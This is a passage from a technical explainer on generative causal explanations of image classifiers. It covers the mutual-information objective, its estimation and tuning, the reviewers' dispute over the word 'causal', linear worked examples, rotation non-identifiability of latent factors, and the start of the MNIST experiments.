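- The arrows must describe how the system works, and not just which quantities occur together. Otherwise an intervention on the graph would have no meaning.
- $Y$ must be the classifier's output, whatever the true label is.
- There must be a path from $X$ to $Y$, because the classifier computes its output from the image.

The last principle rules out the graph that many people would draw for handwriting, in which the writer's decision to write an 8 causes the image.

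Nothing in the graph distinguishes $\alpha$ from $\beta$. Both have an arrow to the image and no causes of their own, and the model draws them independently from the same Gaussian prior. Training has to give $\alpha$ control of every feature the classifier uses, because the graph does not guarantee this. The paper nonetheless describes the classifier as using, by construction, only the features that $\alpha$ controls.

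### Why information flow equals mutual information here

Proposition 2 of the paper states that $I(\alpha\to Y)=I(\alpha;Y)$ in this graph. To see why, compare what happens to $\beta$ when someone sets $\alpha$ with what happens when someone merely observes it. Setting $\alpha$ leaves $\beta$ with its usual distribution:

$$p(y\,|\,do(\alpha))=\int p(y\,|\,\alpha,\beta)\,p(\beta)\,d\beta$$

Observing $\alpha$ leaves $\beta$ with whatever distribution goes with that value of $\alpha$:

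$$p(y\,|\,\alpha)=\int p(y\,|\,\alpha,\beta)\,p(\beta\,|\,\alpha)\,d\beta$$

In both formulas, $p(y\,|\,\alpha,\beta)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to label $y$, averaged over the images that the decoder produces from that pair. Independence enters at this point. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are independent, $p(\beta\,|\,\alpha)=p(\beta)$, and the two integrals are the same. We can therefore replace every $do(\alpha)$ in the definition of information flow with plain conditioning:

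$$I(\alpha\to Y)=\int p(\alpha)\sum_y p(y\,|\,\alpha)\,\ln\frac{p(y\,|\,\alpha)}{\int p(\alpha')\,p(y\,|\,\alpha')\,d\alpha'}\,d\alpha$$

The denominator is simply $p(y)$, the overall frequency of the label, and what remains is the definition of $I(\alpha;Y)$.

The published proof reaches the same result through the do-calculus, a set of rules for replacing interventions with observations. The relevant rule permits this if removing the arrows leaving $\alpha$ would make $\alpha$ and $Y$ independent. In this graph, removing them disconnects $\alpha$ from everything else, so the rule applies. It would not apply if the writer's habits influenced both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because a path would remain from $\alpha$ through the habits and $\beta$ to $Y$. Stroke thickness in the earlier handwriting example was such a case.

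The proof needs slightly less than independence. If $\alpha$ were a cause of $\beta$, the two would be dependent, but setting $\alpha$ would still give the same probabilities as observing it, because nothing upstream of $\alpha$ would affect the label.

### The objective

Training looks for the generative mapping that solves

$$\max_{g}\;\; \mathcal{C}(\alpha,Y)+\lambda\cdot\mathcal{D}\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\,p(X)\big)$$

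The causal influence term $\mathcal{C}$ is $I(\alpha;Y)$. The data fidelity term $\mathcal{D}$ measures how closely the generated images match the real ones, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For images, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use the variational lower bound as $\mathcal{D}$, so they train an encoder alongside the decoder.

Without $\mathcal{D}$, the decoder could bring $\mathcal{C}$ close to its maximum of $\ln 2$ with only two pictures. It could output one that the classifier confidently labels "3" whenever $\alpha$ is negative, and another that the classifier confidently labels "8" whenever $\alpha$ is positive. Neither picture would have to look like a digit, since neural networks often assign confident labels to patterns that mean nothing to people. The explanation would accurately describe how the classifier responds to those two pictures, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to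 know how the classifier handles handwritten digits.

Without $\mathcal{C}$, the model is an ordinary VAE, and nothing in the training objective favors putting the loop in $\alpha$. Locatello and colleagues' rotation argument applies in full, because a decoder can spread the loop over all the factors and still produce the same images. The causal influence term favors keeping the loop in $\alpha$, because rotating part of $\alpha$ into $\beta$ generally lowers $I(\alpha;Y)$.

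However, some ties remain when there are two causal factors. The same kind of rotation can mix $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, and the rotated pair carries exactly as much information about the label because the original pair can be recovered from it. The objective therefore gives good grounds for saying that the classifier responds to $\alpha$ as a whole, but weaker grounds for claims about $\alpha_1$ alone. A VAE encoder can favour some rotations over others because it records a separate spread for each factor, but this preference concerns image compression and is unrelated to the classifier.

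### What the causal influence term rewards

Like any mutual information, $\mathcal{C}$ is a difference between two entropies:

$$\mathcal{C}=H(Y)-H(Y\,|\,\alpha)$$

The first is the uncertainty about the classifier's label over all generated images. The second is the average uncertainty that remains after sorting the images into groups with the same $\alpha$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that detects the colour of simple objects. If we sort the objects by colour, each group gets a single label, so little uncertainty remains and $\mathcal{C}$ is large. Sorting them by shape doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because each group still contains every colour.

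Both entropies are computed over generated images, so the decoder can raise $\mathcal{C}$ in ways that explain nothing about the classifier. It can increase $H(Y)$ by producing 3s and 8s in equal numbers, even if the dataset has nine 3s for every 8. It can also reduce $H(Y\,|\,\alpha)$ by avoiding ambiguous digits, for which the classifier's output is uncertain. Only the data fidelity term penalizes these changes. When a factor sweep jumps from a clear 3 to a clear 8, the data may have a real gap there, or $\lambda$ may be too low.

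The objective contains no penalty for influence from $\beta$, and one of the conference reviewers of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues complained that nothing guarantees $\beta$ will have zero effect outside a simple Gaussian case. A high value of $\mathcal{C}$ does limit that effect, though. The information that all the factors carry about the label splits into two parts:

$$I(\alpha,\beta;Y)=I(\alpha;Y)+I(\beta;Y\,|\,\alpha)$$

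The left side cannot exceed $H(Y)$, so the influence of $\beta$ with $\alpha$ held fixed is at most $H(Y)-\mathcal{C}$, which equals $H(Y\,|\,\alpha)$. This bound is small when $\alpha$ nearly determines the label.

A high $\mathcal{C}$ also means that someone who knows only $\alpha$ can predict the label well. If the best guess is wrong a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, the remaining entropy is at least $2\varepsilon$ bits, so the error rate is at most half of $H(Y\,|\,\alpha)$ in bits. With three labels, $H(Y)$ is at most $\ln 3\approx 1.10$ nats. If $\mathcal{C}$ is 1.03 nats, at most 0.07 nats (0.10 bits) of uncertainty remain, and the guess is wrong at most 5% of the time. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues take a high $\mathcal{C}$ as certifying that the generative model is large enough to explain the classifier, since $\alpha$ here accounts for at least 95% of the labels the classifier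 gives to generated images. With the decoder that has two odd pictures, $\alpha$ would also account for nearly all the labels, so a high $\mathcal{C}$ is informative only alongside a good value of $\mathcal{D}$.

### Estimating the term during training

The integrals in $\mathcal{C}$ have no closed form when the decoder and classifier are neural networks. Each training step therefore includes an estimate from random samples:

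1. Draw $N_\alpha$ values of $\alpha$ from the prior.
2. For each of them, draw $N_\beta$ values of $\beta$.
3. Decode every pair into an image and run the classifier on it.
4. For each $\alpha_i$, average the class probabilities over the draws of $\beta$ to get $\hat p(y\,|\,\alpha_i)$.
5. Average these results over the draws of $\alpha$ to get $\hat p(y)$.

The estimate is then

$$\hat{\mathcal{C}}=\frac{1}{N_\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{N_\alpha}\sum_y \hat p(y\,|\,\alpha_i)\,\ln \hat p(y\,|\,\alpha_i)\;-\;\sum_y \hat p(y)\,\ln \hat p(y)$$

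Suppose we draw two values of $\alpha$ and, for each, two values of $\beta$. With the first $\alpha$, the classifier assigns the label "8" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.85. With the second, it assigns 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15. The overall average of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693 nats, while the average for each $\alpha$ has an entropy of 0.423 nats. The estimate of $\mathcal{C}$ is the difference, 0.270 nats.

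Averaging over few draws of $\beta$ makes the estimate slightly too high. Suppose $\alpha$ had no effect and $\beta$ alone decided the label, giving "8" for half its values. The true $\mathcal{C}$ would be zero, but the average over each group of 25 draws would rarely be exactly 0.5. The label would therefore look slightly more certain within each group than it is, and the estimate would average about 0.02 nats. This bias hardly matters for a causal factor, but it means that a measured flow of 0.02 nats for a noncausal factor is no evidence of influence.

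To increase $\mathcal{C}$, the training algorithm has to know how a small change in the decoder's weights $\theta$ would affect it. The chain rule breaks this down, for each generated image $x$ and its class probabilities $p$, into

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{C}}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

The middle factor is the classifier's gradient. Without it, the training algorithm could compare the scores of two batches of images but could not determine how to change the images to improve the score. Training therefore requires more access to the classifier than the term "black box" suggests. An online service that returns only probabilities would not be enough unless the user estimated the gradient by brute force. The most direct way would take one extra query per pixel, or 784 for a 28-by-28 image. Once the explanation has been learned, producing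 a factor sweep requires only the probabilities.

The sampling also takes a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used 100 draws of $\alpha$ and 25 of $\beta$, so every training step involved decoding and classifying 2,500 images, compared with a batch of 64 or 32 real ones. Over 8,000 steps, this comes to 20 million generated images for one explanation. Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021) at the University of Amsterdam measured the added training time in *[Re] Replication Study of ’Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers’*. For the classifier of 3s and 8s, a plain VAE took about five and a half minutes to train, and the full method took 34. Across three image tasks, the full method took 4.7 to 6.4 times as long.

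Half an hour on a single graphics card is manageable, but the computation required increases with the size of both networks. Verhoeven and colleagues doubted that the method in its current form would work beyond small datasets and simple classifiers. One NeurIPS reviewer expected that explaining a classifier of ordinary photographs would require a generative model of comparable capacity. Another thought it unclear how the method would work for a classifier that relied on many factors at once.

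### Choosing the number of factors and the weight

The user has to choose $K$, $L$ and $\lambda$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues treat this as a constrained problem, in which $\mathcal{C}$ should be as large as possible without $\mathcal{D}$ falling below an acceptable level. (Their text calls the constraint an upper bound on $\mathcal{D}$, but since a higher $\mathcal{D}$ means a better match, it has to be a lower bound.) The procedure has three steps:

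1. Start without causal factors and train on $\mathcal{D}$ alone. Add noncausal factors until $\mathcal{D}$ stops improving. This gives the total number of factors needed to represent the images.
2. Convert one noncausal factor into a causal one, so that $K$ increases by one and $L$ decreases by one. Then raise $\lambda$ until $\mathcal{D}$ is close to its value from the first step.
3. Repeat the second step until $\mathcal{C}$ stops increasing, and keep the settings from just before it levelled off.

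Adding a causal factor changes the balance between the two terms, so the weight $\lambda$ has to be readjusted each time. For the 3s and 8s, the team settled on one causal factor, seven noncausal factors and $\lambda = 0.05$.

The procedure requires a good deal of judgement because the paper does not define when a value has levelled off or come close enough. Verhoeven and colleagues found no implementation of the procedure in the published code and had to supply their own definitions. They counted $\mathcal{D}$ as close enough when it was within 5% of its target, or when the next step would have moved it further away, and they raised $\lambda$ from 0.001 by a factor of about three at a time. For the same digits, they arrived at one causal factor, nine noncausal factors and a $\lambda$ of 0.001, fifty times smaller than the original. They report no significant difference in the results. The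 number of causal factors, which is the setting a reader of the explanation is most likely to take as a finding, was the same in both cases.

$K$ may depend more on the number of labels than on the number of visual cues the classifier uses. A classifier with two labels in effect outputs a single number, the probability of "8". A flexible enough decoder could use one causal factor to rank all images by that number and leave all other variation to $\beta$. $\mathcal{C}$ would then be as high as it can be without distorting the data, and a second causal factor could not raise it. If the classifier responded to both loops and the amount of ink, this one factor would change both together. By the same reasoning, $M$ labels never require more than $M-1$ causal factors. The published settings fit this pattern, with one causal factor for the two-label task and two for each of the three-label tasks,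 but these are only three tasks, and real decoders are less flexible than the argument assumes.

### Earlier uses of mutual information

Researchers had used mutual information to shape or select features well before 2020. The best-known example is InfoGAN, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2016. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second cannot distinguish from real ones. It extends the usual objective with a reward for mutual information between part of the code and the generated image. This can reward a factor for slant because slant visibly changes a digit, whereas the 2020 objective would reward that factor only if the classifier responded to slant.

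Measuring mutual information with a classifier's output was not new either. L2X, a 2018 method by Jianbo Chen and colleagues, selects the few image patches that share the most information with the classifier's output. This produces a mask over pixels, with the limits that all such masks have. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues extended the measure to the factors of a generative model.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers considered the multi-level VAE of 2018 even more closely related. That model separates content from style using images that are already grouped, and the classifier's predicted labels could supply the groups. The reviewer acknowledged that this would be cruder, because an image with a 51% probability of "8" would count the same as one with 99%.

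### The dispute over the word "causal"

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. All four reviewers had reservations about the causal framing. The first called it unnecessary, arguing that interventions and counterfactuals become trivial because the factors have no causes of their own, and that the paper is really about disentanglement. The third considered Proposition 2 more an observation than a result, because in such a simple chain the causal arguments immediately become arguments about information. The fourth found this connection insightful but suggested calling the factors "informative", since readers might otherwise expect the method to uncover causal relations among the features.

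The second reviewer objected to the measure, arguing that mutual information is a type of correlation and that no measure of association can measure causation. The reviewer still held this view after the authors responded. The meta-review of the paper by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues called it borderline and leaned towards accepting it, but said the causal framing still did not seem necessary.

In the final version, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues keep the word "causal" but state that mutual information is generally a correlational measure, and that its causal interpretation here depends on their modelling decisions. They also describe the method as a form of disentanglement supervised by the classifier's probabilities.

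The second reviewer's objection is too strong. In a drug trial that assigns treatment by coin toss, the association between treatment and recovery measures the drug's effect, because nothing else could have produced it apart from chance. The 2020 method works the same way: a random number generator picks $\alpha$, the decoder generates an image from it, and the classifier labels the image. Nothing else connects $\alpha$ to the label. The method is therefore a randomized experiment on the decoder and classifier, and anyone who has both can repeat it.

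The first and third reviewers are right that the causal analysis adds little for this graph, since one could write down the same objective without the concept of interventions. The latent factors can become dependent as soon as someone applies the method to real images. The analysis then becomes useful because it shows which of two different numbers to compute.

The KL penalty pulls the code of each real image towards the prior, but it does not force the factors to be independent across the dataset. In the earlier example, thick strokes and closed loops tend to occur together. If the codes preserve this pattern, encoding real digits and computing the mutual information between thickness and label will give 0.12 nats, even though the classifier ignores thickness. Drawing the factors independently from the prior gives the correct value of zero.

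But independent draws make 25% of the digits thick with open loops, compared with 10% in the data, so the experiment relies more on images of which the decoder has seen few examples. The data fidelity term was supposed to make the generated images match the real distribution, and with independent draws they no longer do. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that priors that encourage independence more strongly would make their causal graph more valid. If stroke thickness and loop shape are correlated in real handwriting, however, a code with independent factors has to describe them in some other way, and its factors may no longer be "loop" and "thickness".

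None of this shows that $\alpha$ caused anything in the world the images come from. A person wrote each real digit, and the encoder computed $\alpha$ from the image afterwards. Two decoders can also generate exactly the same images from different factors, in which case they cannot both have found the true causes of the handwriting.

Kaddour and colleagues describe the more ambitious goal of causal representation learning, which is to recover the variables that generated the data, the causal graph among them and the mechanism that produces each one. The 2020 method learns a mapping from factors to images but assumes that no factor causes another, so it could not show, for example, that writing in haste makes digits both more slanted and less closed.

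Even for the classifier, the experiment establishes only the effect of $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ can change several features of the image at once. Closing the loops of a 3 also adds ink, so a sweep that turns a 3 into an 8 does not by itself show whether the classifier responds to the loops or the ink. A noncausal factor can sometimes help distinguish these explanations. If one thickens the stroke, adding ink without closing the loops, and the output stays the same, then ink alone does not explain the classifier's response to $\alpha$.

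This check is possible only because the data contain thick 3s. Suppose every wolf in a dataset stands on snow and no husky does. A decoder that matches the data will never produce a wolf on grass, so a single factor will change the animal and the background together. A classifier that relies entirely on the snow will then produce the same sweep as one that recognises wolves. Lowering $\lambda$ might allow the decoder to produce a wolf on grass, but it would also allow images unlike anything in the data, and the classifier's response to those would be hard to interpret.

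## Two classifiers simple enough to solve by hand

When the decoder and the classifier are both neural networks, nobody can check whether training has found the best possible factors. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore also studied their objective in a setting where geometry gives the answer. An "image" there is a list of $N$ numbers, each an independent standard Gaussian, so that $X\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$. With $N=2$ the data form a round cloud in the plane, and no direction in it differs from any other. The decoder is linear:

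$$\hat X = w_\alpha\,\alpha + W_\beta\,\beta + \varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\gamma I)$$

Raising $\alpha$ by one unit adds the vector $w_\alpha$ to the image, and each column of the matrix $W_\beta$ is the corresponding vector for one noncausal factor. The last term is random noise with variance $\gamma$. Learning an explanation in this setting means choosing $w_\alpha$ and the columns of $W_\beta$.

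### One boundary and one causal factor

The simpler classifier has a single straight boundary:

$$p(Y=1\,|\,x)=\Phi(a^{T}x)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The probability rises fastest in the direction of the vector $a$ and is 50% wherever $a^Tx=0$. Moving an image at right angles to $a$ doesn't change the probability.

Proposition 3 of the 2020 paper covers one causal factor and $N-1$ noncausal ones, with every arrow scaled to length $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. Here $\mathcal D$ is minus the KL divergence from the real data to the generated images. For every $\lambda>0$, the objective is largest when $w_\alpha$ lies along $a$ and the noncausal arrows are perpendicular to $a$ and to one another.

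The proof starts from $\mathcal C=H(Y)-H(Y\,|\,\alpha)$ and shows that $H(Y)$ is constant. Since $a^T\hat X$ is Gaussian with mean zero, it is as likely to be $u$ as $-u$, and $\Phi(u)$ and $\Phi(-u)$ average to one half. The label therefore equals 1 with probability one half whichever way the arrows point, so $H(Y)=\ln 2$ and only $H(Y\,|\,\alpha)$ can change.

Now fix $\alpha$. Over the draws of $\beta$ and the noise, $a^T\hat X$ is Gaussian with mean $\alpha\,a^Tw_\alpha$ and variance $v=a^TW_\beta W_\beta^Ta+\gamma\|a\|^2$. Averaging $\Phi$ over a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$ gives $\Phi(m/\sqrt{1+v})$, so

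$$p(Y=1\,|\,\alpha)=\Phi(s\alpha),\qquad s=\frac{a^Tw_\alpha}{\sqrt{1+a^TW_\beta W_\beta^Ta+\gamma\|a\|^2}}$$

A steeper slope $s$ moves the probability further from one half at every value of $\alpha$ except zero, which lowers the entropy. The numerator is largest when $w_\alpha$ lies along $a$, in either direction, since flipping the sign of a factor makes no difference. The denominator is smallest when the noncausal vectors are perpendicular to $a$, because changing $\beta$ then doesn't move a sample toward or away from the boundary.

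The remaining term is $\mathcal D$. The generated images have covariance $WW^T+\gamma I$, where the columns of $W$ are the arrows. This equals the identity exactly when the arrows are perpendicular with squared length $1-\gamma$. The arrangement that maximises $\mathcal C$ can also satisfy this condition, so the two terms do not conflict. The weight $\lambda$ still has to be positive, because with $\mathcal C$ alone all the noncausal arrows could lie on top of one another as long as they were perpendicular to $a$.

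A two-dimensional example has $\|a\|^2=1.25$, $\gamma=0.1$ and two perpendicular arrows of squared length 0.9. If $w_\alpha$ points along $a$, the numerator of $s$ is $\sqrt{1.25\times0.9}=\sqrt{1.125}$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{1+0.125}$, so the slope is 1 and $p(Y=1\,|\,\alpha)=\Phi(\alpha)$. Since $\alpha$ is a standard Gaussian, $\Phi(\alpha)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average entropy of $Y$ given $\alpha$ is then half a nat, so $\mathcal C=\ln2-\tfrac12\approx0.193$ nats.

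If we turn both arrows by 45 degrees, the numerator drops to 0.75. The noncausal arrow then also crosses the boundary, which adds 0.5625 under the square root, so the slope is $0.75/\sqrt{1.6875}\approx0.577$. If we turn them by 90 degrees, $\alpha$ has no effect.

| Angle between $w_\alpha$ and $a$ | Slope $s$ | Flow from $\alpha$ (this is $\mathcal C$) | Flow from $\beta$ | Flow from both together |
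|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 45° | 0.577 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.193 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 |

$\mathcal D$ is the same in all three rows because the generated images form the same round cloud each time. Training a plain generative model would therefore not favor any of the rows, whereas $\mathcal C$ favors the top one.

Even the best value, 0.193 nats, is far below the ceiling of 0.693 nats, because the classifier's output is uncertain: even the entire image gives only about 0.221 nats of information about the label. The decoder's noise accounts for the small remaining gap. A low $\mathcal C$ therefore need not count against the causal factors. The earlier bound on $\beta$'s influence, $H(Y\,|\,\alpha)$, is 0.5 nats here, although the true influence is zero.

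The result holds "for every $\lambda>0$" because the arrow length is fixed, but a neural decoder has no such constraint. If the decoder could double the squared length of $w_\alpha$ to 1.8, the slope would rise to 1.41 and $\mathcal C$ would rise by 0.089 to about 0.282 nats, while $\mathcal D$ would fall by only 0.084. The objective would then improve for any $\lambda$ up to about 1, even though the generated images would spread too widely along $a$. Influence and fidelity therefore conflict even with a single straight boundary, and the proposition avoids this conflict by assuming a fixed arrow length.

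### The "and" classifier

The other classifier gives label 1 only when two conditions hold together:

$$p(Y=1\,|\,x)=\sigma(a_1^Tx)\,\sigma(a_2^Tx)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve like $\Phi$, $a_1$ points along the horizontal axis and $a_2$ along the vertical. There are two causal factors and no noncausal ones. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues made the curve so steep in their simulations that the label is effectively 1 in the upper right quadrant and 0 elsewhere. If we also drop the decoder's noise and give both arrows length 1, we can work out the conflict between $\mathcal C$ and $\mathcal D$ exactly.

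Without noise, $\alpha$ determines the label, so $H(Y\,|\,\alpha)=0$ and $\mathcal C$ equals $H(Y)$. In the real data the label is 1 for a quarter of the images, so its entropy is 0.562 nats. Perpendicular arrows reproduce those proportions. But if both arrows lie on the diagonal between the axes, every generated image has equal coordinates, so the two conditions hold or fail together and the label is 1 half the time. $\mathcal C$ then reaches its maximum of $\ln2\approx0.693$ nats. For two arrows an angle $\theta$ apart with the diagonal midway between them, the label is 1 for a fraction $\tfrac12-\theta/360^\circ$ of the images.

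All of this gain comes from distorting the data. The decoder never produces an image that meets just one condition, which makes the label more likely. Without noise, any shared arrow inside the quadrant would work equally well. With some noise, the exact diagonal is best because it moves images away from both boundaries fastest.

$\mathcal D$ penalises the distortion. As the arrows close up, the round cloud flattens towards a line, and the KL divergence works out as

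$$-\mathcal D=\cot^2\theta+\ln\sin\theta$$

This term is zero when the arrows are perpendicular and grows without limit as $\theta$ shrinks, because the arrows approach a single line, and a line gives no probability to images off it. Adding the two terms with weight $\lambda$ and solving gives a definite best angle for each $\lambda$.

| Angle between the arrows | Share of images labelled 1 | $\mathcal C$ (nats) | $\mathcal D$ | $\lambda$ at which this angle is best |
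|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 42% | 0.679 | −2.31 | 0.004 |
| 60° | 33% | 0.637 | −0.19 | 0.11 |
| 80° | 28% | 0.591 | −0.016 | 0.81 |
| 90° | 25% | 0.562 | 0 | none, approached as $\lambda$ grows |

The simulations, which did include noise, showed the same pattern. As $\lambda$ increased, the best arrows spread from 45 degrees in opposite directions. When $\lambda$ is small, both factors would appear to do nearly the same thing, so a user would learn little about a classifier with two separate conditions. As $\lambda$ grows, the factors approach the two conditions. This apparent success depends on the rule that both arrows have the same length.

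### Why two causal factors have no fixed axes

The arrows 60 degrees apart, which point at 15 and 75 degrees from the horizontal, produce exactly the same images as a second pair in which one arrow lies along the diagonal with squared length 1.5 and the other is perpendicular to it with squared length 0.5. $\mathcal C$ and $\mathcal D$ are therefore the same for both pairs. A user shown the first pair, whose arrows have equal length, would see one factor that mostly controls the first condition and one that mostly controls the second. A user shown the second pair would see one factor that raises both coordinates together and another that raises one coordinate while lowering the other.

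In general, this is the earlier rotation argument applied to the causal factors alone. Let $R$ be any rotation of them, and define

$$\alpha'=R\,\alpha,\qquad g'(\alpha',\beta)=g(R^T\alpha',\beta)$$

The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on distance from the origin, so $\alpha'$ has the same prior as $\alpha$ and is still independent of $\beta$. The images are the same and $I(\alpha';Y)=I(\alpha;Y)$, so no term in the objective changes. With two or more causal factors, the objective can at most determine the subspace they span, not the separate axes within it.

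Looking at each axis separately can be misleading, even for the linear classifier. If we treat both of its factors as causal, $\mathcal C$ is 0.193 nats at every angle (last column of the first table). But a chart of single flows would show two equally important factors at 45 degrees, and one important factor and one with no effect at 0 degrees. Both charts would be correct about their own factors, although the classifier and the generated images would be identical.

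Even the subspace is not unique if the user allows too many causal factors. In three dimensions, with the linear classifier and two causal factors, every plane that contains $a$ scores 0.193 nats, so the second direction in that plane is arbitrary.

Fixing the arrow lengths removes the ambiguity only in special cases. Two arrows can turn in one way, and equal length imposes one condition, which usually leaves a single pair, up to order and sign. Three arrows can turn in three independent ways, but equal length imposes only two conditions, so it usually doesn't determine the arrows. When the arrows are perpendicular and equally long, as they are under Proposition 3 or in the limit of large $\lambda$, turning them keeps their lengths equal, so the rule doesn't narrow the choice even in the plane.

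A score that adds up the influence of single factors depends on the axes. For the linear classifier, the average of the two single flows is 0.097 nats when one arrow lies along $a$ and 0.087 when both are at 45 degrees. For the sharp "and" classifier, it is 0.216 with the arrows on the two conditions and 0.193 with both on the diagonal. This agrees with the simulations, in which the averaged single score was the only one of the four that did not favour putting both arrows on the diagonal. The averaged score would recover the two conditions of the "and" classifier, but it is zero for the exclusive-or of two squares because it misses influences that exist only in combination.

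A neural decoder can also undo nonlinear changes of the code. For example, a swirl that rotates each point $(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)$ about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, and the decoder can reverse it before generating the image. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues covers such nonlinear changes as well as rotations. If the prior is uniform, for example, we can transform each factor into a Gaussian, rotate, and transform the result back.

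Locatello and colleagues concluded that disentanglement needs assumptions about both the model and the data, and that researchers should state those assumptions.

### The axes a VAE prefers

In practice, VAEs often learn factors that match something recognisable because of a detail of the encoder. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) show in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* that rotating the code does not change the ideal variational lower bound if the encoder can return any distribution. Real encoders break this symmetry by recording a separate spread for each factor. Researchers adopted this restriction, known as a diagonal posterior, mainly for convenience.

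The encoder adds independent noise to each factor, which blurs the decoded image. The KL penalty increases with precision, so the encoder in effect has a fixed amount of precision to divide among the factors. Rolínek and colleagues show that for two factors, after the best division, the remaining blur is proportional to the product of the arrow lengths. Rotating the code does not change the area spanned by the arrows, and for a given area the product is smallest when the arrows are perpendicular. In their worked example, rotating a good code by 45 degrees more than doubles the blur, from 24.5 to 52.4 on the same scale.

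For the "and" classifier, the two arrows of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart have lengths whose product is 1. The perpendicular pair that makes the same images has a smaller product, $\sqrt{1.5\times0.5}\approx0.87$, so a VAE would favour it. The equal-length rule and the VAE thus give different axes for the same images and classifier. The VAE's axes are the diagonal and the direction across it, neither of which is one of the classifier's two conditions.

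*Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019) proves that, for a linear decoder, the arrows at the best solution are exactly the scaled principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) adds that with a diagonal posterior, only the order and sign of the factors remain undetermined. The axes are determined only if the data vary by different amounts along them. The round cloud in Proposition 3 varies equally in every direction, so a VAE would have no preferred axes there.

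For neural decoders, the theory applies locally, around each image, and assumes that every factor is either encoded precisely or ignored. Rolínek and colleagues found that this assumption held for at least 90% of training time on all five of their datasets. They also trained a version whose encoder could return correlated noise, which restores the symmetry. On dSprites, a set of simple synthetic shapes, the disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12. The effect was smaller on handwritten digits, where their measure of distance from perpendicular axes was 1.59 for an ordinary VAE, 1.93 with correlated noise and 2.11 for a random decoder. The preference exists on the kind of image that the 2020 method explains, but it is weak. It also concerns variation in pixels, and does not favour axes that separate the classifier's cues from one another.

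### What newer identifiability results add

A model is identifiable if the data determine its factors up to changes that don't matter, such as their order. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* defines two factors as distinct if, at every image, small changes in them change the pixel values in perpendicular directions, a property the VAE favors by accident. The paper proves that independent factors of this kind are identifiable if at most one of them is Gaussian and the decoder meets some further technical conditions. The 2020 method gives every factor a Gaussian prior, so the guarantee does not cover it.

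The same paper proves a version for dependent factors, which requires the range to be bounded and every combination of values to be possible. Altitude and temperature meet the second condition, since a heated room on a mountain can exist, but the example of wolves that always stand on snow does not, because a wolf never appears without snow.

These theorems supply the explicit assumptions that Locatello and colleagues had asked for, so they are better described as an answer to the impossibility result than as a challenge to it, which is how the paper presents them. The experiments support the role of perpendicular directions. When the researchers replaced the diagonal posterior with a more flexible one and left the rest of the VAE unchanged, one standard score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on a dataset of rendered 3D shapes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, averaged over ten runs.

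*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) tests the common measures of identifiability on synthetic data and finds none that meets all its requirements. For example, the mean correlation between learned and true factors approaches its maximum of 1 when the true factors are highly correlated, even if the learned factors thoroughly mix them. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* uses that measure for its dependent factors, but it also reports a distance that is zero only when the factors are recovered correctly, and the two measures agree.

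Other recent work encounters the same rotation problem. *DSReg* (2026) points out that a user gets no warning when the axes have rotated, and it adds a signal that does change under rotation, taken from the pattern of dependencies among the factors. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) studies the codes that the model CLIP assigns to images and captions. It proves that the classical Varimax procedure finds a unique rotation, up to order, if the codes have enough statistical structure. A Gaussian cloud lacks this structure because it looks the same from every direction.

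*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) suggests that explaining several classifiers at once would not be enough to fix the axes, at least in the linear case. It considers many prediction tasks that depend on the same few hidden directions. Once the tasks differ enough to involve all of those directions, they determine the shared subspace, but they determine the axes within it only up to rotation.

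*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) gives conditions under which an explanation method can recover concepts from a trained encoder up to order and scale, even when the concepts are correlated in the data. The conditions again restrict how each concept may affect the image. None of these results guarantees that the individual factors of the 2020 method are identifiable, so a claim about $\alpha_1$ alone needs separate evidence, such as agreement across training runs. When there is only one causal factor, as in the explanation of 3s and 8s, a rotation can only flip its sign, because there is no second causal axis to mix it with. The seven noncausal factors in that model can still rotate among themselves, so the objective doesn't support a label such as "thickness" for any one of them.

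## Experiments on handwritten digits and clothing images

No formula gives the best factors when the decoder and classifier are both neural networks, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues had to judge their method by what it produced. They explained three small image classifiers and examined factor sweeps for each. For one, which classified clothing, they also measured how much each factor affected the output.

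### Threes and eights

The digits come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals that machine-learning researchers have long used as a first test. Each image is a 28 by 28 grid of grey values. The classifier has two convolutional layers, which detect small patterns such as edges and corners anywhere in the image, and two more layers that combine the results into a score for each label. After 20 passes through the training images of 3s and 8s, it classified 99.6% of the test images correctly.

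The explanation has one causal factor, seven noncausal factors and $\lambda=0.05$, and is shown as a grid of images. The middle image in each row is the decoder's reconstruction of a real digit from its encoded form. One factor decreases to the left of this image and increases to the right, while the other seven stay fixed. A coloured border around each image shows the label the classifier assigns.

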